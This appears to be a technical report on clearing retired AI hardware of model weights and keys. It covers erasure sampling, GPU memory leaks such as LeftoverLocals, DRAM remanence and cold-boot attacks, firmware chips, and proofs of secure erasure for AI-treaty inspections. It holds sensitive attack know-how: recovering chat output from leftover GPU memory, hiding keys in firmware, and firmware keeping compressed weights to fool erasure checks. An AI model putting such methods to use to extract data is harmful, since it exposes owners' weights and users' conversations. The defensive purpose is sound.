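The case for sampling comes from manufacturing, where factories test some of their output to confirm that the process is working. DestructData argues that erasure needs the same quality control, which it says was almost completely absent before late 2012. The company has a commercial interest in more checking, but the argument is sound. If a firmware fault had left data on 100 of the 2,000 drives, checking 10% of the lot would miss the problem only about once in 50,000 lots.

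Cost is another reason to sample. EPA recommends measuring all of an item whenever practical, but acknowledges that this is often neither practical nor cost-effective. It warns that always requiring full measurement could push owners to throw away anything that might be contaminated, even if it is reusable. Savannah River's staff similarly shredded working computers.

NIST's current approach, which emphasizes an organization's overall sanitization program, also depends heavily on a reliable process. This makes sense for a large organization that disposes of many drives holding ordinary data, because a good program prevents more leaks than occasional spot checks do.

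An AI facility retiring 2,000 drives cannot use sampling to show that failures are rare enough when one leaked drive would be a disaster. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 wiped drives fail, it would have to check about 300,000 drives (three divided by the failure rate) and find no failures. A company that wipes millions of drives a year could collect that evidence.

If the process really fails only once in 100,000 drives, and the failures are independent, a lot of 2,000 has about a 2% chance of containing a missed drive. Sampling 299 of those drives and finding them all clean lowers that only to 1.7%. Nearly all the assurance would come from the earlier evidence that the process works.

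NIST's 2014 guidelines, as DestructData quotes them, called for staff to verify every item and then recheck a random subset, so the sample was an extra check on top of full verification. Medsger and colleagues report that, on a used laptop's unallocated space, their sampling method was about 50% faster than wiping everything and 99.84% accurate. They still recommend wiping everything on drives that forensic laboratories reuse for evidence, because those laboratories have zero tolerance for leftover data. A company releasing drives that held frontier weights has just as much reason to tolerate none.

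The case for checking every one of those drives is stronger, particularly since a partial read takes only minutes. The company can read a random 10% of each drive, and read in full any drive with an error or an uncertain history. An independent examiner can then recheck a random subset with different software. The company still needs chip-level tests on a few identical drives to check the spare flash.

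Examining even one drive can reveal a fault that affects every drive with the same firmware. Rarer faults are much harder to rule out. With five clean drives, the laboratory can rule out, at 95% confidence, only a fault that affects about 45% or more of all the drives. It would need 59 clean drives to rule out one that affects 5%. A few chip examinations therefore provide good evidence of how the firmware normally behaves, but weak evidence about occasional failures.

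If the examiner finds one unerased drive in a random 10% of the lot, a simple estimate is that about ten drives in the lot still contain data, nine of them outside the sample. Erasing the one drive again therefore isn't enough. The company should keep all 2,000 drives until it knows why the erasure failed and which other drives the same cause could have affected.

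## Accelerator memory and firmware: what survives power-off

An accelerator has no drive for an inspector to read back, but while it runs a model, its memory can hold a large share of the weights. Whether any of that data leaves with a retired board depends on three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Can one program read data that another program left on a running accelerator?
- How long does the memory keep data after someone cuts the power?
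- What could the board's small permanent chips still hold?

The best-known recent leak of AI data from accelerators happened on running machines, but a buyer usually receives a board that has been without power for days. Chips that retain data without power therefore matter more when an owner decides whether to release the board.

### Data left between programs on a running accelerator

Most accelerators used for AI are graphics processing units (GPUs). An operating system makes sure that a program given main memory can't read what the previous program left there. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2016) found that GPU memory lacked this protection. The researchers read memory that other programs had finished with and recovered parts of web pages shown in Chrome, including the address bar, and text from PDF documents open in Adobe Reader.

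The same researchers described a risk for cloud companies. If a company reassigns a GPU from one customer's virtual machine to another's while the physical server stays on, the GPU keeps the first customer's data in memory. An AI company could make the same mistake by moving a server from a closed research cluster to a customer service without switching it off.

NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM)* explains that on the GH200 and later systems that combine a CPU and GPU, the operating system can by default manage the GPU's memory along with its own. The GPU's memory may therefore have held data that the AI software didn't put there.

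#### What LeftoverLocals leaked

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) describes a newer leak of this kind in *local memory*, a small, fast store inside each of a GPU's compute units. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop card, has 84 compute units with 64 KB each, or about 5.5 MB. On affected GPUs, nothing reliably cleared this memory between one program's work and the next, so an attacker's program could copy whatever data remained.

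The researchers tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers. One program filled the local memory with a known value, and a second looked for it. They found the leak on devices from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. The NVIDIA and Intel devices they tested returned only zeros.

They then ran a chat model with 7 billion parameters on the AMD card. The model had 33 layers, and each could leave up to 5.5 MB behind, which adds up to about 181 MB per query. Roughly half of this was weights, and the rest was the data the weights were applied to.

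One query exposed about 80 MB of weights, far too little to rebuild the model. This was less than 2% of the full model, which is about 4.4 GB at 5 bits per weight. The researchers instead used the leaked weights to identify which public model the victim was running. Since anyone can download that model, they then needed only the 4 KB of data going into its last layer to work out each word of the reply. They could read the victim's conversation with a few words missing, repeated or wrong.

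To simplify the demonstration, the researchers replaced one routine in the victim's software with a more conventional version. They say a more complex attack would work without this change.

The attacker must run a program on the same machine while the victim is using it, and must already be able to get the model's weights. A buyer of a used GPU can't do either. LeftoverLocals is therefore a threat to users' conversations on shared machines, but it is not evidence that a resold GPU still carries weights. A disposal company that cites it to sell GPU shredding is misapplying the research.

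#### The manufacturers' fixes

| Manufacturer | Response |
|---|---|
| AMD | Added an operating mode that clears data between programs, but left it off by default |
| Apple | Fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 laptop still leaked in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Released a firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | Released a fix in December 2023, after Google found the leak on some of its GPUs |
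| NVIDIA and Arm | Said their current devices were not affected |

AMD's fix, which matters most to data centres, is a new GPU mode. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, says the mode stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears its registers between them. An administrator has to turn it on, and AMD expects it to slow down machines that would otherwise run several programs at once. AMD lists software versions that support the mode for data-centre accelerators including the MI300X. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* recommends the same mode for a related leak.

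Installing the latest driver therefore isn't enough, and operators that share AMD accelerators between users need to check the setting on each machine. Fixes can also take time to reach users. In July 2024, six months after the disclosure, Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) still marked the relevant firmware package as vulnerable in every release it listed, and listed the fix as deferred.

Some newer GPUs have stronger protection for shared use. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) notes that GPUs have historically had weaker safeguards against leftover data than ordinary processors. It lists memory encryption and isolated programs among the features of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Before relying on the encryption at disposal, an owner should ask NVIDIA whether it covers data held in the GPU's own memory or only data moving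 to and from it, and check whether the encryption was on.

### Data left after the power goes off

A server's main memory and its accelerators' memory are both *dynamic random-access memory* (DRAM). A DRAM chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip must refresh its cells by reading and rewriting them, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Without power, refreshing stops and the data begins to fade.

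Data in DRAM doesn't fade as soon as the power is cut, because most cells can hold it much longer than the refresh interval. Engineers call the physical traces of data that persist after power-off, deletion or overwriting *remanence*. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) showed that most computers' memory kept its contents for several seconds at room temperature, even when removed from the motherboard. That was long enough to copy a usable image of the whole memory, including encryption keys, in what is called a *cold-boot attack*.

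Memory chips lose data more slowly when cooled. The 2008 researchers cooled memory to −50 °C with a can of compressed air, and the memory kept 99.9% of its data for minutes, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023). If one bit in a thousand is wrong and the errors are independent, a 256-bit key has a 77% chance of being intact, and an 8-bit weight has a 99.2% chance. A thief who obtained the memory in that state would have a nearly complete copy of its contents.

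Estimates of how long memory holds data after power-off differ. *Dataplant* (2019) gives "some seconds", with longer times for cooled memory, while *Simultaneous Many-Row Activation in Off-the-Shelf DRAM Chips* (2024) gives up to several minutes. Both may be right, because cells leak at different rates and the usable time depends on the temperature and on how many errors an attacker can tolerate.

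#### Newer memory

*Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, still treats cold-boot attacks as a concern for modern systems. Many newer processors scramble data before storing it in memory, but *Dataplant* cites research showing that scrambling doesn't stop a cold-boot attack. An owner therefore shouldn't count scrambling as encryption.

None of these retention times is for *high-bandwidth memory*, the stacked DRAM used in most large accelerators, and none is identified as a measurement of DDR5, the current generation of server memory. The physics is the same, but the rate of leakage depends on the chip's design and temperature. An accelerator that has just finished a heavy job is hot, which should make its data fade faster, though this is an inference rather than a measurement.

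High-bandwidth memory is also harder to steal. Its stacks sit in the same package as the processor, so a thief can't pull one out and plug it into another computer, as they could with a main memory module. They would have to restore power to the accelerator quickly and read the memory before anything overwrote it. Dell lists main memory modules of up to 256 GB for one of its GPU servers. A 256 GB module has room for a quarter of the weights of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight.

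But the thief would have to be in the server room and would usually have only seconds or minutes after shutdown. A buyer who receives the module a week later would be too late.

#### How long to wait

Researchers who design defences against cold-boot attacks must assume that an attacker will restore power almost immediately. *CODIC* (2021) therefore proposes erasing the memory as it powers back on, before anyone can read it. *Simultaneous Many-Row Activation in Off-the-Shelf DRAM Chips* describes how to overwrite up to 32 rows of cells at once, so that a chip could destroy its contents quickly.

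Unplugging a retired server and waiting is much simpler. If the longest retention time at room temperature is about five minutes, an hour's wait is 12 times as long and a day's is 288 times as long. Hardware often sits in a storeroom for weeks, so waiting a day adds very little delay, and it leaves a wide margin for memory whose retention time nobody has measured.

Staff should pull the mains cables rather than rely on a software shutdown, because parts of a server stay powered while it is plugged in. They should also leave the hardware at room temperature for the whole wait, since a board that goes straight into an unheated truck in winter will lose its data more slowly. The record should show when the power was cut and when the equipment left the room.

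Overwriting the memory before shutdown adds protection against someone who reaches the server in the first few minutes after power-off. It also helps when the owner plans to reassign the server soon.

#### Traces from ageing

Waiting doesn't remove every trace. A transistor held at the same voltage for a long time becomes very slightly slower, and the change depends on whether it was carrying a 0 or a 1. In *Pentimento*, Drewes and colleagues used this effect to recover data that earlier users had left on programmable chips, including chips rented from Amazon's cloud service. Users of these chips can decide how the internal wires connect, so the researchers could build a sensor that timed signals along the same wires the earlier design had used.

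The method recovers one bit from each wire it measures. The attacker has to know where in the chip the earlier user's design held each bit, and the bit must have stayed the same long enough to leave a measurable change. The method therefore suits an encryption key that sits in one place for weeks better than a model, which would require measuring billions of bits.

The experiment also concerned wires in programmable chips rather than DRAM cells, so it doesn't show that a buyer could recover weights from an accelerator's memory. An owner who has used programmable chips to process long-lived keys has more reason for concern, and the simplest response is to replace the keys when disposing of the chips.

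### Data in the server's permanent chips

The small flash chips that store firmware, settings and passwords keep their contents when the power is off. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a GPU server from 2021, lists these chips and records what each one is for and whether ordinary software can write to it.

It has no column on how to clear the parts, so the last column in this table suggests steps that fit each part's purpose.

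| Part | Size | Can user programs or the operating system write to it? | Purpose | Reset and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main BIOS chip | 32 MB | No | Start-up code | Restore factory settings, reinstall the firmware and compare it with the manufacturer's copy |
| BIOS password memory | 16 bytes | Yes | Password for changing settings | Clear the password, then confirm that the server no longer asks for it |
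| Management controller storage | 8 GB | No | Firmware, drivers and diagnostics | Factory reset, then check for accounts, certificates and logs |
| Trusted Platform Module | 128 bytes | Yes | Encryption keys | Clear it, then confirm that the old keys no longer work |
| Internal USB drive | Varies | Yes | General storage | Remove it and treat it as a drive |
| Network firmware chip | 8 MB | Yes | Firmware | Reinstall the firmware and compare it |
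| Front-panel flash chip | 4 MB | No | Service tag and copies of event logs | Ask Dell how to clear it, then check for logs |
| Storage controller's backup flash | 8 GB | No | Cached drive data after a power failure | Remove the controller unless Dell can show how to clear the chip |

A "No" in the third column means only that ordinary software can't write to the part during normal operation. Sensitive data may still reach it by another route. For example, the management controller is marked "No", but administrators can store accounts and certificates on such a controller through its own interface. The front-panel chip is also marked "No", but it keeps copies of the server's event logs.

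The clearest example is the backup flash on the storage controller, an H745. The controller uses 4 GB of DRAM to hold data on its way to and from the drives, and if the power fails, it copies that data to an 8 GB flash chip. Pulling the plug clears ordinary memory, but here it could save up to 4 GB of recently used data to flash, enough for 4 billion weights at 8 bits each. Dell also notes that the chip isn't visible to the server's main processor, so a check that runs on the server can't read it.

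An owner should let the server shut down normally, so that the controller can finish writing to the drives, and then unplug it. Any past sudden power loss is a reason to treat the controller as storage media. The controller is optional, so an owner has to check which one is installed.

#### Where manufacturers' statements differ

Manufacturers describe similar chips differently and disagree on which parts keep their contents. In a 2023 statement for servers that Nutanix sells, Supermicro says the BIOS chip holds user data and is erased with a hardware programmer, a device that connects directly to the chip. In its XE8545 statement, Dell says only that the main BIOS chip holds start-up code and that ordinary software can't write to it, so an owner might not think to erase the chip.

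The same Supermicro document describes a small battery-powered memory that holds settings as volatile, and tells the owner to remove both mains power and the battery for two minutes. In its statement for the PowerEdge R750xa, another GPU server, Dell calls the equivalent memory non-volatile because the battery keeps its contents when the server is unplugged. Staff who relied only on the word "volatile" might leave the battery in and assume the settings were gone.

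Some manufacturers give more guidance on clearing memory. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XR12 includes a column on how to clear each memory, but it lists some parts as not clearable by the user. If one of these parts could hold sensitive data, the owner has to get help from the manufacturer, replace the part or destroy it.

### What is known about the accelerator board

Dell's XE8545 statement covers a server built mainly to run GPUs, but it has no entry for a GPU board. An owner who used it as a complete list would check the power supplies' microcontrollers and miss the GPU boards, the most valuable part of the machine.

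NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100 lists an 8-megabit (1 MB) chip that stores the GPU's start-up firmware. The chip could hold about 31,000 encryption keys, but only one-millionth of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight. NVIDIA's *Version 580.126.16(Linux)* release notes also mention an InfoROM, a small permanent store of information about the GPU that the driver checks. Neither document lists all the chips on the board that keep data without power.

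Customers have asked for one. In *P6000 letter of volatility*, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum requested a document for a workstation GPU that would answer four questions:

1. Which volatile and permanent memory does the board have?
2. What kind of data does each part store?
3. Can a user access it?
4. How can the owner erase it?

*Statement or Letter of Volatility* is a similar request for several other graphics cards. NVIDIA does issue such documents for some products. For example, it published a certificate of volatility for its Jetson Thor modules, which are small computers for robots and other machines (NVIDIA, 2025). A data-centre customer could reasonably ask for the same document as a condition of buying thousands of accelerators.

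Nobody is likely to leave a useful model on a 1 MB firmware chip by accident, because the chip is too small. The more realistic risk is a small secret, such as a key that an insider with a hardware programmer hides in unused space on the chip.

#### What a firmware check can show

Reinstalling firmware overwrites the parts of a chip that the update covers, but it may leave other areas unchanged, such as settings, logs and unused space. A version number that matches the latest release therefore doesn't show that the rest of the chip is clean.

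NVIDIA's guide to the DGX H100 and H200 describes checking firmware signatures and encrypting each class of firmware with its own key. A valid signature is good evidence that nobody has changed the signed code, but it gives no information about data in areas the signature doesn't cover.

A stronger check is to read the whole chip with a hardware programmer and compare it with a clean copy. Some differences are normal, because each board has its own serial number and settings. The examiner needs the manufacturer to explain which areas should vary, and should investigate differences anywhere else. Encrypted firmware looks random, so searching it for suspicious data won't work. The examiner can still compare it byte for byte with the manufacturer's file if the chip stores the firmware in the same form as the file.

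These chips are small enough to read in full. Apart from the two 8 GB chips and the optional USB drive, the permanent chips in Dell's list hold a little over 100 MB in total, so sampling parts of a chip would save almost no time. The hard parts are reaching the chips without damaging the board and getting a trustworthy copy to compare them with.

### Clearing an accelerator board for release

A defensible clearance combines a power-off period with a check of every permanent chip. For a working board, the owner could take these steps:

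1. Record the board's model, serial number and firmware versions, along with the server it came from.
2. Get the manufacturer's answers to the four questions about its memory, and compare the chips on the list with those on the board.
3. Overwrite the accelerator's memory while it is still in the server, if the software allows it.
4. Shut the server down normally, disconnect all power and leave the board at room temperature for a recorded period, such as 24 hours.
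5. Restore factory settings and reinstall the firmware in a test machine that holds no sensitive data, then disconnect the power again.
6. Read the permanent chips directly and compare them with clean copies, at least for boards that handled frontier weights.
7. Replace any passwords, certificates or keys that could have reached the board, and record who accepted the result.

Step 3 requires confirming that the overwrite reached all of the memory. One way is to fill the memory with data that the device can't easily recreate, then query the device about the contents. Cryptographic proofs of erasure are based on this approach.

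Replacing keys is worth doing even when every other check succeeds, because a stolen key is useless once it no longer unlocks anything, whereas a copied model stays useful to a thief. After replacing the keys, an owner doesn't have to prove that every byte of a tiny chip is clean, unless an old key could still decrypt files copied earlier or an insider may have written other data to the chip.

As with drives, the amount of work can depend on the board's history. For most boards, the power-off period, factory reset and new keys would be enough. Reading the chips directly makes more sense for boards from a closed training cluster and for any board that someone under suspicion has handled.

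#### Boards that no longer work

A board that won't start is harder to clear because the owner can't run a factory reset or reinstall the firmware. Its DRAM will still lose its contents without power, but a technician may be able to read the firmware chips with a chip programmer.

NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023) describes two services that let DGX A100 and H100 owners keep failed parts they can't return because the parts may hold sensitive data. One covers only solid-state drives, and the other covers all components. Both require an active support contract, and each distributor decides whether to offer them. According to NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet*, the company also offered the broader service for the DGX-1, an earlier server with P100 or V100 accelerators.

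NVIDIA says sensitive data may remain in "system memory", but doesn't distinguish memory that loses its data without power from memory that keeps it. NVIDIA's services let customers keep parts for a fee, which shows that customers worry about returning boards, but not that anyone has recovered data from a returned accelerator. The broader service is still worth having for an owner of frontier weights, because it avoids a dispute over a part that nobody can test.

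#### Missing evidence

An owner following these steps would have to rely on judgement in several places. The 24-hour wait, for example, is set well above the retention times measured in other types of memory, and a published test of high-bandwidth memory could replace it with a measured figure. A laboratory could fill a spare accelerator's memory with a known pattern, cut the power for different lengths of time and measure how much of the pattern remained. It would first have to check whether the accelerator writes zeros to its memory at start-up, because it might otherwise mistake those zeros for data that had faded.

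There is less evidence about the chips on accelerator boards that keep data after power-off. Researchers have bought hundreds of used drives and taken solid-state drives apart to test their erase commands, but there seems to be no comparable published study of second-hand AI accelerators. Such a study could read all of these chips on a few dozen retired boards before and after a factory reset, to show what data they normally hold and how much of it the reset removes.

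The owner can run a small version of this study on its own boards. If the chips hold only firmware and hardware settings, the owner has good reason to use the shorter procedure for similar boards. If they still hold network addresses, user names or keys after a reset, the owner should stop releasing that model of board until the manufacturer supplies a reset that removes them.

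## Cryptographic proofs that memory has been erased

A *proof of secure erasure* is an exchange in which a checker fills a device's memory with new data and then confirms that the device is storing all of it. If the new data takes up the whole memory, there is no room for the old data, so the checker doesn't have to rely on the device's own report. In *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability*, Hao, Clarke and Zorzo (2014) point out that existing erasure software returns only "success" or "failure", which users can't easily check, as Drive B's false report of success showed.

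Cryptographers developed these proofs for sensors and other cheap devices, mainly to remove malicious software before installing new code. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) notes that erasing memory also protects the previous owner's data when a device changes hands. That makes the proofs a candidate for retired AI hardware, although most tests so far have used devices with less than a megabyte of memory.

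### The Perito and Tsudik protocol

Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, introduced the idea. In the simplest version of their protocol, for a device with n bits of writable memory:

1. The checker generates n random bits and sends them to the device.
2. The device writes them over everything in its memory.
3. After the last bit arrives, the device sends all n bits back.
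4. The checker compares them with the originals.

A device with n bits of memory that secretly keeps b bits of old data has only n − b bits of space for the new data. It has to guess the rest, with a 1 in 2ᵇ chance of being correct. For a 32-byte key, that is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The device must not start replying before the checker has finished sending, because otherwise it could return each bit as it arrives and then forget it.

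The data must also be incompressible. If the checker sent only zeros, the device could store a note that every bit was zero and keep nearly all of its old data. Random data has no pattern that would let the device store it in less space.

The checker can avoid storing 80 GB of random bits by using a cipher to expand a 32-byte key into a long random-looking stream, then generating the same stream again when the reply arrives. The key has to stay secret until then, because a device that had it could store only the key and regenerate the stream on demand.

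#### A shorter reply

Sending everything back is slow on a weak radio link, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device return a short value computed from all the data. This value is a *message authentication code* (MAC), which also depends on a key. The key is the last 128 or more bits of the random data. The device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, so it has to store all the earlier data until then. An ordinary hash wouldn't work, because the device could update the hash as the data arrived without storing any of the data.

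Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) note in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* that the security proof for this version is informal and doesn't specify what properties the MAC needs. Returning all the data over a fast cable avoids that uncertainty and only about doubles the transfer time.

To save more work, the device can calculate the MAC over a random selection of blocks. Perito and Tsudik describe a sensor with 5,120 blocks, 1% of which still hold old data. They say that checking 512 blocks would detect the old data 99.94% of the time, but their formula, 1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵¹², gives 99.4%. Even the correct figure is for a large remnant, since 1% of an 80 GB accelerator's memory is 800 MB.

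In a test of the full protocol on a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and calculating the MAC took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the algorithm.

#### Outside help and extra memory

A device with access to another computer can cheat by forwarding the random data to it, keeping its own old files, and having the other computer compute the answer. Perito and Tsudik therefore assume that the device communicates only with the checker, and suggest jamming its radio to enforce this.

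Isolation is easier for a retired accelerator, because the owner can put it in a test machine with one cable to the checker's computer. But the test machine has its own memory and perhaps drives, so the checker has to control that machine or include its memory in the proof.

Perito and Tsudik also assume that nobody has modified the hardware. An attacker who adds a memory chip can store the random data there and keep the old data in place, and no exchange of messages can rule this out.

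Finally, the device needs a little working memory to run the protocol. The versions they built used 200 to 274 bytes, and 264 bytes can hold eight encryption keys. They suggest also including this memory in the MAC, which requires the checker to work out exactly what it should contain.

### Sending less data

Sending enough data to fill the memory takes a long time on a slow connection, so later researchers have the checker send a short random value, which the device expands to fill its memory. It is hard to ensure that the device can't store only the short value and recreate the rest when asked.

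*One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2010) presents hash functions that a device can calculate with a set amount of memory but not with slightly less. A correct answer therefore shows that the device used the required amount. The security proof treats the underlying hash as perfectly random, a common assumption in cryptography.

Gil-Pons and colleagues report that the work this scheme requires grows with the square of the memory size. An 80 GB accelerator holds 2.5 billion 32-byte blocks, and the square of that is about 6 × 10¹⁸. At a billion steps per second, and ignoring constant factors, the calculation would take about 200 years.

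*Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014) reduces the work so that it grows only slightly faster than the memory, but gives a weaker guarantee. According to Gil-Pons and colleagues, the scheme provably erases only 1/32 of the memory, which is 2.5 GB of an 80 GB accelerator. The other 77.5 GB may well be erased too, but the proof doesn't cover it. The paper also proposes a second scheme, whose proof assumes that the device can't calculate a hash while it is answering the checker. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues say in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) that they don't know how anyone could enforce this.

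#### Timed challenges

Bursuc and colleagues wanted a proof that works even when the device can communicate with an accomplice. Their main scheme has three stages:

1. The checker sends a short seed. The device uses it to calculate a long series of values called *labels*, each of which depends on earlier ones, and fills its memory with them.
2. The checker asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations, one at a time, and measures how long each answer takes.
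3. The checker accepts the proof if every answer is correct and arrived within the time limit.

An honest device has stored the labels, so it only has to look up each answer. A device that has discarded the requested label must first recalculate many others, so its answer arrives late. An accomplice's answer also arrives late if the accomplice is far enough away.

The strength of the proof depends on how many challenges the checker sends. In an example from Gil-Pons and colleagues, 71 challenges are enough to show that a device with 8 KB of memory has erased 90% of it, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cheating device passes. A device that has failed to store a fraction f of its blocks has a roughly (1 − f)ʳ chance of passing r challenges, so showing with the same confidence that a device has stored 99.99% of its blocks takes about 69,000 challenges.

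Like other sampling methods, this would probably miss a single key. On an 80 GB accelerator, 69,000 challenges have about a 1 in 36,000 chance of landing on a particular 32-byte block. An owner concerned about keys should therefore use a version that checks every block.

| Scheme | Data the checker sends | Growth in the device's work | Share of memory provably erased | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
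| Perito and Tsudik | As much as the memory holds | In proportion to memory | All, but the proof is informal for the MAC version | The checker must block it |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | A short value | With the square of memory | All | The checker must block it |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | A short value | Slightly faster than memory | 1/32 | The checker must block it |
| Bursuc and colleagues, main scheme | A seed and timed challenges | Slightly faster than memory | Most, depending on the number of challenges | Allowed from far enough away |

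Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three small processors with 138 to 440 KB of memory. All seven were feasible, although they could take several seconds on slow devices. None was best in every setting. Connection speed affected the results more than the theory had suggested. An 80 GB accelerator has about 180,000 times as much memory as the largest device they tested, so these timings are weak evidence about AI hardware.

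### An 80 GB accelerator and a 7.68 TB drive

A fast cable makes the original protocol practical. The table assumes that the checker can send and receive 5 GB per second and that the hardware can keep up.

| | 80 GB accelerator | 7.68 TB drive |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fill it with random data | 16 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Time to fill it and read everything back | 32 seconds | 51 minutes |
| Old data that could survive in 0.01% of the memory | 8 MB | 768 MB |
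| Old data that could survive if the device has 7% more memory than the checker thinks | 5.6 GB | 538 GB |

The 7% error is the most serious problem for the drive. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight takes 500 GB, so a complete copy could fit in the space the checker does not know about while the drive passed every challenge. More challenges would not help, because they would all test the known 7.68 TB.

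The writing speed is also optimistic. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey from Amodo Design, describes filling a 1 TB flash drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB per second over the whole drive. At that rate, a 7.68 TB drive would take nearly 13 hours to fill. Data-centre drives may be much faster, but an owner planning a large job should measure how fast a drive writes when it is almost full.

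### What real hardware does to the proof

Solid-state drives contain spare flash, so the checker will almost certainly underestimate their capacity. A second random fill would usually remove old data from the spare area, but the proof would not show that it had. To cover this area, the checker would need a special manufacturer's mode that gives access to every physical block.

Ordinary firmware leaves old data in the spare area regardless of what the data contains, but malicious firmware could choose what to keep. It could also compress the old data, since only the checker's new data has to be incompressible. For example, it could fit weights saved at 16 bits into a quarter of the space by reducing them to 4 bits, with some loss of quality.

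A proof of erasure protects against false reports from a drive's firmware if the checker knows the drive's true capacity. A drive with exactly 7.68 TB of flash could not store 7.68 TB of random data and keep even 1 GB of old files, whatever its firmware did. Because the firmware could also misreport the capacity, that figure has to come from another source. An inspector can open the drive, identify each flash chip and add up their capacities.

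Chips that the owner has overlooked, such as a storage controller's backup flash or a network card's memory, need the same inspection. Each could hold old data, or store part of the random data so that another component didn't have to. The checker has to fill all of them at the same time, because wiping them one after another would let the old data move from one to the next.

Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only the device being checked, and an employee may already have copied the weights to another drive. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters and leaves a cluster. If recording began before the weights arrived, the record could help detect an earlier copy sent over the network, but it would not reveal a drive that someone carried out.

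The proof also does not rule out recovery of the data in a laboratory. Bursuc and colleagues and Gil-Pons and colleagues distinguish these proofs from permanent data destruction, which has to withstand advanced forensic techniques. In NIST's terms, filling every address on a drive clears it, and the proof provides unusually good evidence that the overwrite happened. A drive that held frontier weights would still need to be purged or destroyed.

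### Memory wipes in proposals for AI agreements

Since 2025, researchers have proposed using similar proofs to check that governments or companies are keeping to an agreement that limits AI development. Such an agreement might let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. The inspectors would not trust the data centre's operator or its hardware. A memory wipe would delete any new weights the operator had secretly accumulated, and the operator could then load only approved models.

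A company retiring a server wants its own data gone and worries about faults, thieves or a dishonest contractor. An operator bound by an agreement may instead want the old data to survive, and can spend a lot of money preparing the hardware to help it cheat.

*notes on software based compute usage verification*, a December 2025 post, considers a treaty to pause AI development. It describes "memory exhaustion protocols", in which inspectors make the operator use up its memory, and gives a simplified model based on NVIDIA's H100. The model omits communication between accelerators, which a real inspection would have to consider because one machine could help another.

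*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* goes into more detail about what a wipe would have to achieve. If a rack has 100 accelerators with 192 GB each, inspectors who want to leave no room for a hidden 1 GB model must account for all but 0.005% of the memory. The post concludes that wipes every few minutes could seriously disrupt secret training, but rates the method "maybe impractical", partly because inspectors may not know about all the memory in the operator's hardware. Spare flash causes the same capacity problem on a single drive.

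Other proposals rely less on memory wipes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper, lists them as an additional defence alongside physical monitoring, isolation from outside networks and repeating computations on several trusted machines. This seems a more realistic use, since a wipe that misses some memory can still make cheating harder when other checks are in place. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) covers a related test that checks whether data is actually in an accelerator's memory without relying on trusted firmware, but the test does not prove erasure.

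### Tests on data-centre hardware

Amodo Design's work with NVIDIA's H200, which samdorey describes, comes closest to a test on data-centre accelerators. The team measured how quickly the H200 could fill memory using the method from Bursuc and colleagues. The team ran the basic algorithm on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, and erased more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of working memory and all of an attached flash drive.

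The device must compute far more labels than it stores, because the stored labels have to be hard to recalculate. For 130 GiB of memory, it would have had to compute about 2,000 times as many, which would have taken more than 60 hours on the server's main processor. Splitting the memory into small sections greatly reduced the work. The team also extrapolated its results to the GB200, a newer NVIDIA system. From the H200 measurements, it estimated that it could wipe the memory of one GB200 compute tray in 43 minutes. Adding the tray's 15 TB of flash storage could take more than 24 hours if the drives were no faster than the one the team tested.

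The time limit also needs more work. The team assumed that a challenge and its answer take 1 millisecond, during which the server's processor can calculate about 40,900 hashes. Recreating a missing label takes at least 65,536, so that processor would be too slow to cheat, but one that hashes 1.6 times as fast would have enough time. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so the limit also would not exclude a helper in the next rack or even another city. Inspectors would have to disconnect neighbouring machines, wipe them at the same time or set a much shorter limit.

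The team had not yet calculated how long the challenges would take. It had also corrected its first published results, which left out part of the security requirement. It hopes to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, but drivers and the operating system need some memory to run the test. If 1 GiB were left unwiped in each of the 18 trays in a GB200 rack, the rack would have room for a hidden model of about 19 GB, far above the treaty proposal's limit of about 1 GB. A 43-minute wipe also takes much too long to repeat every few minutes.

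None of these sources reports a complete proof on a data-centre accelerator, including both filling the memory and answering the challenges. A company retiring its own boards could attempt one under easier conditions, because it needs to wipe each board only once, can isolate the board on a test bench, and can send 80 GB of random data directly instead of having the board calculate labels. The proof would not cover the driver's share of the memory, but that share loses its contents when the board spends a day without power.
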